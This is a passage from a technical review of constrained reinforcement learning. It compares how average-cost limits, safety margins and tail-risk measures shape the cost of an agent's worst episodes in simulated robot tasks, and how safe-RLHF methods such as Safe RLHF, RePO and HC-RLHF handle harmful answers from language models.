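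In this setting the limit itself is uncertain, and the agent estimates it by averaging all the noisy samples it has received so far. To encourage exploration, the method also treats rarely tried actions as safer than the data suggest. The margin has to compensate for both this optimism and ordinary error.

How fast the margin can safely shrink depends on how fast the errors shrink. Suppose the error in round k can put the true cost up to 1/√k above the limit used in training. A margin of 1/√k covers this error in every round. If lowering the cost by one unit reduces reward by one unit, the agent gives up about 200 units of reward over 10,000 rounds. With a margin of 1/k, it would give up only about 10, but in round 100 the margin covers only 0.01 of a possible error of 0.1. Violations could add up to almost 190 over the 10,000 rounds.

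Earlier methods with margins kept total violation nearly constant only under the weak measure, which lets cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. Zuo and colleagues prove a nearly constant bound for the strong measure, which doesn't allow this offsetting. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound doesn't grow with the number of episodes K.

FlexDOME makes slower progress on reward than the √K methods described earlier. Its total reward shortfall can grow like K^(5/6), so halving the average shortfall per episode can take 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for the √K methods. However, the √K methods can keep accumulating violations and don't guarantee that the final policy is good. FlexDOME also needs to know how much slack the safest policy has, and the proofs cover only problems with small, finite sets of states and actions. In tests on such problems, Zuo and colleagues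 report violations close to zero in each episode.

### What a margin leaves unchanged

An agent uses up a lower budget just as it uses up a higher one. With a training budget of 2.0, the job agent's measured average settles at exactly 2.0, so the margin of 0.3 is its only protection against measurement error. If costs are actually 20% higher than measured, the true average is 2.4, and the agent is again over its real budget of 2.3.

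Adding a margin to the average-cost limit also doesn't change which violations the agent prefers. Lowering the budget to 2.0 removes only the mild shortcuts on kind B, so one job in ten still has a cost of 20.

A larger margin makes these jobs rarer but no less severe. To cut them to one job in twenty, the designer has to lower the budget to 1.0, which reduces the reward to 2.0. Even then, the worst 5% of jobs cost 20 on average, or 25 if the original measurement was wrong.

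## What do experiments on simulated control tasks show?

Simple arithmetic gives the best policy for the job example, but nobody can calculate the best policy for a robot with dozens of sensor readings. So only experiments can show whether trained agents reach their constraint limits and which episodes contain the harm. Most of these experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym tasks.

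In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot, either Point or Car, has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Every episode has a new layout, and the cost of a step is the number of safety rules the robot is breaking. The locomotion tasks are the speed-limited runs from earlier sections, with the robots HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Hopper. Both kinds of task normally have an average cost budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

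### Agents often miss the limit

Fan and colleagues built a training method that deliberately aims for the cost limit. One part of each update raises reward in a direction that leaves cost unchanged, as long as the step is small. The other part moves the average cost up or down towards the limit, more strongly when the gap is larger.

Fan and colleagues compared their method with CRPO and ESPO on PointGoal1, a task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. CRPO improves reward while the policy is within its cost limit and otherwise reduces cost. ESPO combines the two aims according to how much the reward and cost gradients agree. Fan and colleagues' method stayed near the limit and earned the most reward, while CRPO and ESPO settled well below the limit.

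The method stayed near the limit, which shows only that the second part of the update works. Its higher reward is better evidence that leaving budget unused reduced reward, as the boundary theorem suggests. But the three algorithms also differ in ways other than budget use, and Fan and colleagues say that one task doesn't establish a general ranking.

More common methods miss the limit both above and below. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier added, on four navigation and four locomotion tasks with a cost budget of 25. When they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, the sixteen average costs ranged from 1.6 to 548, with none between 8 and 45.

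There are several possible reasons. The boundary theorem describes the best policy, and these agents may be far from it, since they trained for only a million steps, or about a thousand full episodes. The tests used the final policy, which may still have been oscillating when Lagrangian training ended. In one run on Ant with a changing multiplier, the agent earned 2,715 per episode about two thirds of the way through training, but its final policy earned −628. The tests also always used the mean of the policy's action distribution, whereas the agents sample from that distribution during training, so training controlled the cost of a slightly different policy.

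### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming mainly asked how cost varies between episodes. They measured CVaR with α = 10%, which for 100 episodes is the average cost of the ten worst. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25, the same number as the budget.

The table gives their results for five algorithms on three navigation tasks, averaged over the training runs. Return is the total reward of an episode. The last column is the average cost of the other 90 episodes, calculated from the two columns before it. The three algorithms with "Lagrangian" in their names use a multiplier, as does FOCOPS. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), instead searches for the best policy that is close to the current one and, by its estimates, within the budget.

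| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Average cost | Worst ten episodes | Other 90 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
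| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

Across the policies, the worst ten episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so no policy was tail-safe. Most policies also exceeded the budget on average. The three with the highest reward on PointGoal1 would still exceed it on average without their ten worst episodes. Their costs were too high in almost every episode, and reporting their average cost would have revealed the problem.

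Only CPO shows the pattern in the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. Its average cost of 19 is within the budget, but its worst ten episodes average 139 and account for nearly three quarters of its total cost. It also hardly does the task, with a return of 2.9 where others get 25. Two other algorithms had similar results on PointPush1, the task with the box. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, and an algorithm by Tetteh and Fleming had 20 and 204. Both had a return of about zero.

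In the last case, practically all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. If costs are never negative, that tenth can average at most ten times the overall average, and it reached this maximum, averaging 204 against an overall average of about 20.

### Tighter constraints on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget with four kinds of stronger constraint. They ran 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, each with different settings and one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run):

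- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict which states would lead to a violation. Most versions pursued reward only where they predicted none.
- In 4 runs, the agent saw its remaining budget and received a penalty once it was used up, as in Sauté RL.
- In 12 runs, the multiplier followed the cost of the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- In 9 runs, the agent also learned the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and the penalty applied to the upper end of that distribution.

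All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the cost tail stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the versions with a multiplier, only those with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their average cost was far over the budget. On PointButton1, return was near zero at every setting, with cost tails of 200 to 420.

Tetteh and Fleming plotted how cost built up within episodes and found that the worst navigation episodes collected violations over large parts of their length. A robot that stops in a hazard would do this, since every further step there adds cost, which could explain how a robot that earns no reward causes so much cost. Tetteh and Fleming themselves suggest that the hazards lie where the task requires the robot to go, so any penalty that discourages the violations also discourages the task.

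Longer training may help more than this would imply. Chemingui and colleagues trained agents on PointGoal1 for ten million steps, ten times as long, and their SteinGate method kept 98.7% of episodes within a cost of 25. Its return in those episodes was 9.8, well below the 25 that the unsafe agents earned, but it did not collapse.

CPO also behaved differently in the two studies. After a million steps, Tetteh and Fleming's version had an average cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. In the last fifth of Chemingui and colleagues' ten million steps, only 26% of CPO's episodes kept their cost within 25, and those episodes had an average return of 19.2. Tetteh and Fleming's version may have had a low average cost simply because it had learned less of the task.

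### Running robots

On the locomotion tasks, several methods did bring the tail within budget. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, uses a fixed multiplier and applies the penalty to the highest quarter of predicted costs. While it gathers data, it also shifts its actions towards those that look promising on an optimistic estimate. They adapted it from ORAC, which McCarthy and colleagues published in 2025. (McCarthy and colleagues report the worst half and worst quarter of episodes, on modified tasks with 400 steps and a budget of 10, so their figures are not comparable with these.)

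Each cell gives the return, then the average cost of the worst ten episodes. The table uses Tetteh and Fleming's new implementation of WCSAC, a method by Yang and colleagues that assumes costs are normally distributed.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868; 0 | 2,656; 0.9 | 1,617; 10.7 | 877; 1.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255; 597 | 2,909; 6.1 | 1,273; 6.8 | 1,164; 97 |
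| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,146; 581 | 171; 15 | 551; 54 | 517; 18 |
| WCSAC | 2,756; 0 | −683; 4.5 | 481; 34 | 1,016; 180 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a tail of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian limits only the average, but it was also tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d, and it had a higher return than OQ-SAC on Ant. WCSAC was tail-safe on Ant, but its return was negative.

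OQ-SAC's success does not depend on applying its penalty to the tail of the predicted cost either. When Tetteh and Fleming applied the penalty to the average predicted cost instead, the agent was still tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The same was true when they removed the shift towards promising actions. On Hopper, both simpler versions received more reward (1,246 and 1,162) than the full one (877).

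The fixed multiplier probably matters more. It is 25 on HalfCheetah, where the agent earns about 2.9 per step, so the penalty for a single step over the speed limit is almost nine times the reward for a normal step. With this penalty, the agent never exceeds the limit. On the other three tasks, OQ-SAC's average cost is between 0.1 and 2.4, less than a tenth of its budget. The tail can be at most ten times the average, so an average below 2.5 keeps the tail below 25.

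These agents control the tail by staying far from the boundary. This gives up little reward, because using the whole budget would allow speeding on only 25 of 1,000 steps. The cost of a step also depends only on speed, which the robot controls directly, whereas a navigating robot has to avoid hazards whose positions change between episodes.

A safety margin worked the same way. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 25, 10 and 5 and judged them all against a tail limit of 25. On Hopper, both were tail-safe with a budget of 5. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with a budget of 10 but earned 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe there at any of the three budgets. Each result comes from a single run, so the results show that a margin can work but not how reliably.

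### Safe episodes with high return

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to how often an agent produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. In 200 episodes per task, OQ-SAC kept the cost within 25 in every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with a typical return above 2,900. Its safe episodes on PointGoal2 had a return near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

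This describes the results well but explains less than it seems to. Tail safety requires at least nine in ten episodes to cost 25 or less, so a tail-safe policy with a high return must produce many safe episodes, usually with high returns. The measure also depends on both the trained agent and the task, so a designer can't use it to predict whether some other agent could do better. Tetteh and Fleming call the link an empirical association.

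They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one run for each number and everything else fixed, including a multiplier of 0.06:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within 25 | Worst ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail generally grows with the number of hazards, except in the run with two hazards, where the agent failed to learn the task. That run had the highest share of safe episodes, but its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. Each row is a single run, so the table can't separate the effect of hazards from luck.

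The run with one hazard is the study's best example of a capable agent that is safe on average but not in its worst episodes. The ten worst episodes had an average cost of 40.9, which adds 4.1 to the average over all 100. The other 90 had costs of at most 25 each, so the overall average is at most 26.6 and probably well below 25. The average for the worst ten is 1.6 times the budget of 25, a much smaller ratio than in the more dramatic cases the title refers to.

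### Do agents cause rare harm because it pays?

The theory of average budgets predicts that a good optimizer will accept severe violations if they earn enough reward per unit of cost. Tetteh and Fleming's results don't show that this is what happened.

If agents were causing harm in their worst episodes to earn more reward, the agents with the largest tails should tend to earn the most. The navigation results in the table tend to show the opposite. On PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the agent with the larger tail has the lower return, and on PointGoal1 the three agents with the highest returns have the three smallest tails. The pattern looks more like robots sometimes getting into trouble and being unable to get out. A proper test would train agents to the same average cost at different levels of skill and check whether the tail grows as they improve.

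The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It is a preprint from October 2026. Most results are averages of three training runs, and each run's tail estimate uses ten episodes. At least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so any difference between the two groups could be the cause. The tail results for the 38 runs and the hazard counts also come from settings tried once each.

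An older experiment fits the theory better. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues tested agents on a simulated double pendulum, which they designed so that more reward tends to mean more cost. The system is deterministic, and they ran each policy for 100 episodes from different starting positions, with a cost budget of 40. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both met the budget on average, but they pursued reward from some starting positions and avoided cost from others, so episode costs varied widely. In a few episodes, they behaved much like an agent with no cost limit. Sauté had the best overall results on this task.

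This resembles how the job agent takes shortcuts on some kinds of job but not others. But Sootla and colleagues don't report how much reward each starting position offered per unit of cost, so the match with the knapsack rule is only plausible.

Their results on Safety Gym's navigation tasks are weaker evidence, because they set the budget at the average cost of an agent trained without a cost limit. Such a budget hardly constrains the average, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO still had many costly episodes. Stooke and colleagues' PID controller made training steadier in the same tests but gave similar final results, as expected, because a steadier multiplier doesn't change which cost distributions a limit on the average permits.

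### Methods that limit frequent or severe violations

Few studies of other methods report costs in the worst tenth of episodes. Keswani and colleagues, for example, use the tail of the cost distribution to adjust their multiplier, but their Safety-Gymnasium results give only average costs, according to Tetteh and Fleming. Other studies report only how often an episode exceeds the limit.

Chemingui and colleagues measured the share of episodes that stayed within a limit of 25 over the last fifth of training, with six runs for each result. They compared SteinGate with CPO, Sauté, EVO and Simmer. EVO fits a curve to the most extreme costs, and Simmer is a version of Sauté that changes the budget gradually during training. Each cell gives the share of episodes within the limit and the average return of those episodes.

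| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%; 19.2 | 25.7%; 22.9 | 77.5%; 47.2 | 57.8%; 18.2 |
| EVO | 98.8%; 3.7 | 99.7%; 3.2 | 99.0%; 44.3 | 99.5%; 15.6 |
| Sauté | 56.3%; 14.3 | 57.5%; 17.5 | 99.2%; 41.3 | 99.8%; 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8%; 12.3 | 69.8%; 15.6 | 91.5%; 40.8 | 97.7%; 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%; 9.8 | 99.8%; 12.7 | 99.2%; 46.2 | 99.7%; 16.8 |

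All four tasks are navigation tasks, but the return given up for safety differs a lot between them. On the two circle tasks, SteinGate kept at least 99% of episodes within the limit and earned 92% to 98% of CPO's return. On the two goal tasks, it earned only about half of CPO's return. The division between navigation and locomotion in Tetteh and Fleming's results may therefore be too coarse.

These shares don't show whether SteinGate is tail-safe. If the 1.3% of PointGoal1 episodes over the limit each had a cost of 200, and the other episodes in the worst tenth each had a cost of 10, the worst tenth would have an average cost of about 35.

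Sauté is supposed to keep every episode within the limit, but on the goal tasks it did so in little more than half of them. In Sootla and colleagues' own 2022 tests, only a few Safety Gym episodes exceeded the limit. They warned that the method is harder to use in Safety Gym because the tasks give very small rewards per step, which Sauté replaces with a penalty. They also found that limiting the average of the worst 1% of episodes still left many violations and failed on another task, in which a robot arm has to reach a target.

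Of the methods they compared, Chemingui and colleagues tested only SteinGate at several cost limits on PointGoal1. Its average cost settled below the limits of 25 and 40 and fluctuated closely around the limit of 10. Return rose with the limit, so the agent did use a larger budget, though not all of it.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary, a method that uses their Cantelli condition, with 30 runs per result, far more than the other studies. They required that at most 2% of episodes exceed a cost limit. They used their own versions of standard tasks, so the returns are not comparable with those above. In EcoAnt, a robot has to run on a limited battery. PointGoal is modelled on PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 100. IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares to avoid.

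| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 1.00 |
| CPO on the violation count | 3.0%; 203 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 0.96 |
| PPO with a multiplier on CVaR | 4.8%; 48 | 4.5%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 1.00 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%; 123 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 81 | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Each cell gives the share of episodes over the limit and the return, both averaged over the second half of training. CPO on the violation count was set to enforce the 2% limit directly, but ended up above it on all three tasks. Canary stayed below 2% in every run on EcoAnt and in 87% of runs on the other two tasks. Tangri and Calliess call it the only method that reliably meets the limit in every environment. That is fair for the three tasks together, but on PointGoal the CVaR version of CPO also met the limit in 87% of runs,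 with a return no lower than Canary's.

Canary gives up a lot of reward to keep violations low. On EcoAnt, it broke the limit in 0.2% of episodes when 2% was allowed, and it earned 40% of the reward that CPO earned with a 3% violation rate.

The shape of the cost distribution makes a normal approximation, like the one in WCSAC, risky here. On EcoAnt, Canary's average cost was typically about six standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, violations would occur about once in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

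In every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary's final policies broke its Cantelli condition, but most still kept violations of the underlying limit under 2%, because the condition is much stricter than the limit.

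## Do language models trained under an average safety limit show the same pattern?

A language model that answers questions resembles the job agent more closely than a running robot does. Each prompt is a job, and each answer is one episode. An answer can earn reward by being helpful and incur cost by being harmful, and refusing is usually the safe way to handle a prompt.

### Safe RLHF

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so a single ranking mixes judgments of the two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or harmful.

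A second model, the *cost model*, learned harm from these rankings and labels. An answer on the border between safe and harmful has a cost of 0, harmful answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. The model treats C as the evidence that an answer is harmful, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}} .$$

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost over prompts instead and trained with a Lagrange multiplier. The designer can lower the limit to make harmful answers rarer.

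An answer with a cost of −5 has a 0.7% probability of being harmful, and at −15 the probability is practically zero, so the two answers are about equally safe for a user. But when costs are averaged, the second answer lowers the total by ten more units, enough to offset an answer with a cost of 10, which is almost certainly harmful.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, through three rounds of training. According to their annotators, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, so a model trained under an average limit can give few harmful answers. Part of the drop may be due to the training prompts, because from the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Dai and colleagues also trained with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none matched the balance that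 the changing multiplier reached. They see the multiplier's fall once the model meets its limit as an advantage, because it avoids needless caution. The fall also weakens the pressure to remove the remaining harmful answers.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called this offsetting *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model that answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5 meets an average limit of zero, even though the second answer's cost is above zero.

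They then looked for the effect in training. They chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, close to and below zero. On the last set, the model met the limit before any training, yet nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make the model safer. In the last steps, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the method Peng and colleagues propose. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

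This is good evidence that an average limit can leave many violations in place, but weaker evidence that optimization causes them. The unsafe answers on the third set came from the untrained model, and the average was below zero because Peng and colleagues selected prompts that met that condition. Testing the knapsack rule would have required comparing how much helpfulness the model gained per unit of cost on different prompts.

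### Counting only positive costs

Their remedy, RePO, removes the credits. It replaces each cost with its positive part and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big] .$$

In each batch, RePO separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones. The update optimizes only for helpfulness on safe answers, and weighs helpfulness against harmfulness on unsafe ones, with λ as the weight on harmfulness. As with a limit on every job, λ can then never fall, so Peng and colleagues cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. Under a cap, enough helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer, so RePO discourages violations without ruling them out.

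The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which also limits average cost but learns directly from preference data without reinforcement learning. An answer counts as safe by the cost model if its cost is at most zero, and by GPT-4o if it scores above 5 out of 10.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None of the three | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
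| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None of the three | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B met its average safety limit of zero by a wide margin, but almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe, which the average alone would not reveal.

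The same margin shows that these models did not settle at the limit. Their slack should have lowered λ until they used it up. One reason it didn't may be that Peng and colleagues kept λ from falling below 1 in the Llama3.2-3B run with Safe RLHF, so cost was always penalized. A job agent with a budget of 10 and a minimum λ of 1 would likewise settle at an average cost of 2.9 or less.

The two judges' ratings differ a lot, partly because they covered different prompts. The cost model rated answers to the test prompts of the dataset used in training. GPT-4o rated answers to 100 of those prompts and to 418 others, on subjects such as hate speech and physical safety. On the 100 test prompts, it rated 81% of the answers from Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF as safe, and 94% of RePO's. On the physical safety prompts, which ask for things like a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour, it rated only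 22% and 49% as safe. RePO therefore still did better under an outside judge, but both methods did much worse on prompts unlike those they trained on.

The cost model's ratings are weaker evidence because the same model supplied the cost during training, and RePO trains directly on the positive costs that the measure counts.

The RePO and Safe RLHF runs differ in more than the positive-part rule, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that rule alone. For Llama3.2-3B, RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's and scaled the reward down to a twentieth, while the settings listed for Safe RLHF include no reward scaling. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was a public one that Dai and colleagues had trained. Both starting models are also far smaller and older than the chatbots people use in 2026.

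### A stated probability of meeting the average

A model can also miss its average limit without anyone noticing, because the measured average comes from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside and trains on the others. It then measures the costs of the trained model's answers to the m unused prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

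$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

Here C̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. The method returns the model if U is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The probability that it returns a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most δ. To make the model likely to pass, training uses a stricter constraint, which applies the limit to the measured mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

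The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose the job agent has to pass this test with a budget of 2.3, a δ of 10% and 1,000 test jobs. The bound is about 0.24 above the measured average, so the agent needs a true average of about 2.06 to pass half the time. At that average it still takes the ordinary shortcut, with its cost of 20, on every kind C job. The training constraint does discourage spread, but it multiplies the standard deviation by a factor that shrinks as the batch and the test set grow, whereas the factor in Tangri and Calliess's Cantelli condition stays the same.

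Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 10% and a limit of zero, and it never returned a model over the limit. This fits the guarantee but barely tests it, since a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 runs.

They also trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the first three and exceeded −9 and −12. One run per limit proves little, but it shows that a language model can finish training above its average limit, as many of the simulated robots did.

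The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection would break the second assumption. The limit of zero is also less meaningful than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues' cost model learns only from comparisons, which don't change if the same number is added to every cost, so a cost of zero need not match the border that annotators draw between safe and harmful.

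### A fixed penalty on the average

Adjusting λ during training can make it unstable, and Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep it fixed. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - d\big\} .$$

The formula looks like RePO's, but RePO takes the positive part of each cost before averaging. Pandit and colleagues average first, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. They say their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each sample, and argue that a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle.

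In the job example with a budget of 2.3, average cost is penalized only above the budget, at a rate of λ per unit. A shortcut on a kind B job earns 1 per unit of cost. If λ is 1.5, the agent takes these shortcuts only until average cost reaches 2.3. If λ is 0.8, it takes them on all kind B jobs, and average cost rises to 2.9. A high enough fixed penalty therefore leads to the same policy as the average budget, including a cost of 20 on one job in ten.

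Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, the best policy for their objective earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the limit by at most ε. Exceeding the limit by more would incur a penalty larger than any possible gain in reward. In practice, they use a moderate λ without calculating this bound.

Their change to the cost model may matter more for compensation. They argue that comparisons distort Safe RLHF's costs by pushing the less safe of two harmless answers towards a positive cost. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe cost of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith.

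Their own cost model is a classifier trained only on labels. It gives every answer a cost between 0 and 1, so no answer can offset another with a negative cost. By Markov's inequality, a limit of 0.1 on the average cost would allow at most 20% of answers to have a cost of 0.5 or more. Pandit and colleagues report that the classifier agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, and that human evaluators preferred their method's answers in about 60% of comparisons.

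### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

A designer can compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model instead of limiting one number. The reference's cost has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the new model's cost if, for every threshold, the new model's cost exceeds it no more often than the reference's does. If both models answer the same number of prompts and each list of costs is sorted, every cost in the new model's list is then at most as high as the matching cost in the reference's list, so a safe answer cannot make up for a worse harmful one.

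Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a method called RAD on this idea, but the constraint they train with is looser. It requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\}\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa ,$$

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and w sets how much each quantile counts. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores every quantile that got worse.

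Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 10, while the new model's costs are −30 and 25. With equal weights, the improvement counts only the half whose cost fell, so it is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which satisfies κ = 10. But the harmful half has become more harmful, and the average cost has fallen by only 2.5. The new model would fail an ordinary limit on average cost set 10 below the reference model's average.

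Chittepu and colleagues say the guarantee holds only when no quantile gets worse, and they expect that condition to be nearly met by the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst share of answers, as CVaR does, is safer because improvements among safe answers then don't count.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared it with Safe RLHF at a matching limit, using three random seeds. The table's third column gives the fall in average cost from the reference model as a share of the fall that Safe RLHF achieved. The last column gives how often GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD model's answer less harmful than, as harmful as, or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

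| Training | Safe by the cost model | Fall in average cost | HarmBench: win, tie, lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 100% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 106% | 38%, 22%, 40% |
| RAD, weight near one quantile (VaR) | 88% | 53% | 40%, 29%, 32% |
| RAD, weight on the worst share (CVaR) | 97% | 92% | 29%, 47%, 25% |
| RAD, weight rising exponentially | 96% | 107% | 28%, 52%, 20% |

The version with CVaR weights gave fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher. The reduction was small, and the reward model scored the CVaR version's answers as less helpful. On HarmBench, its lead over Safe RLHF was well within the variation between seeds. With equal weights, RAD was no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from a constraint that does not single out the worst answers.

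### Setting the price after training

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a language model can sit at its limit, although its method doesn't train the model. The method samples several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. A binary search on a small set of prompts finds λ in advance.

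The theory includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π_ref. For a given λ, the best policy is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right) ,$$

where r and c are the reward and cost of answer y to prompt x. Raising λ shifts probability gradually towards answers with lower cost, so the average cost can fall smoothly to the limit, without the jumps that kept the job agent from settling.

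In the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, a λ below the calculated value broke the limit, and a larger one met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Chittepu and colleagues found the same on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the search aims for the limit, these results confirm the calculation but don't show whether ordinary training would reach the limit.

Among the methods Chittepu and colleagues compared, Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of their new method hardly changed whether λ was 0, the calculated 0.6 or 2.0. They attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the ratings would also be flat if the cost model partly measured something that an outside judge would not rate as harmful.

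### Agents with spending limits

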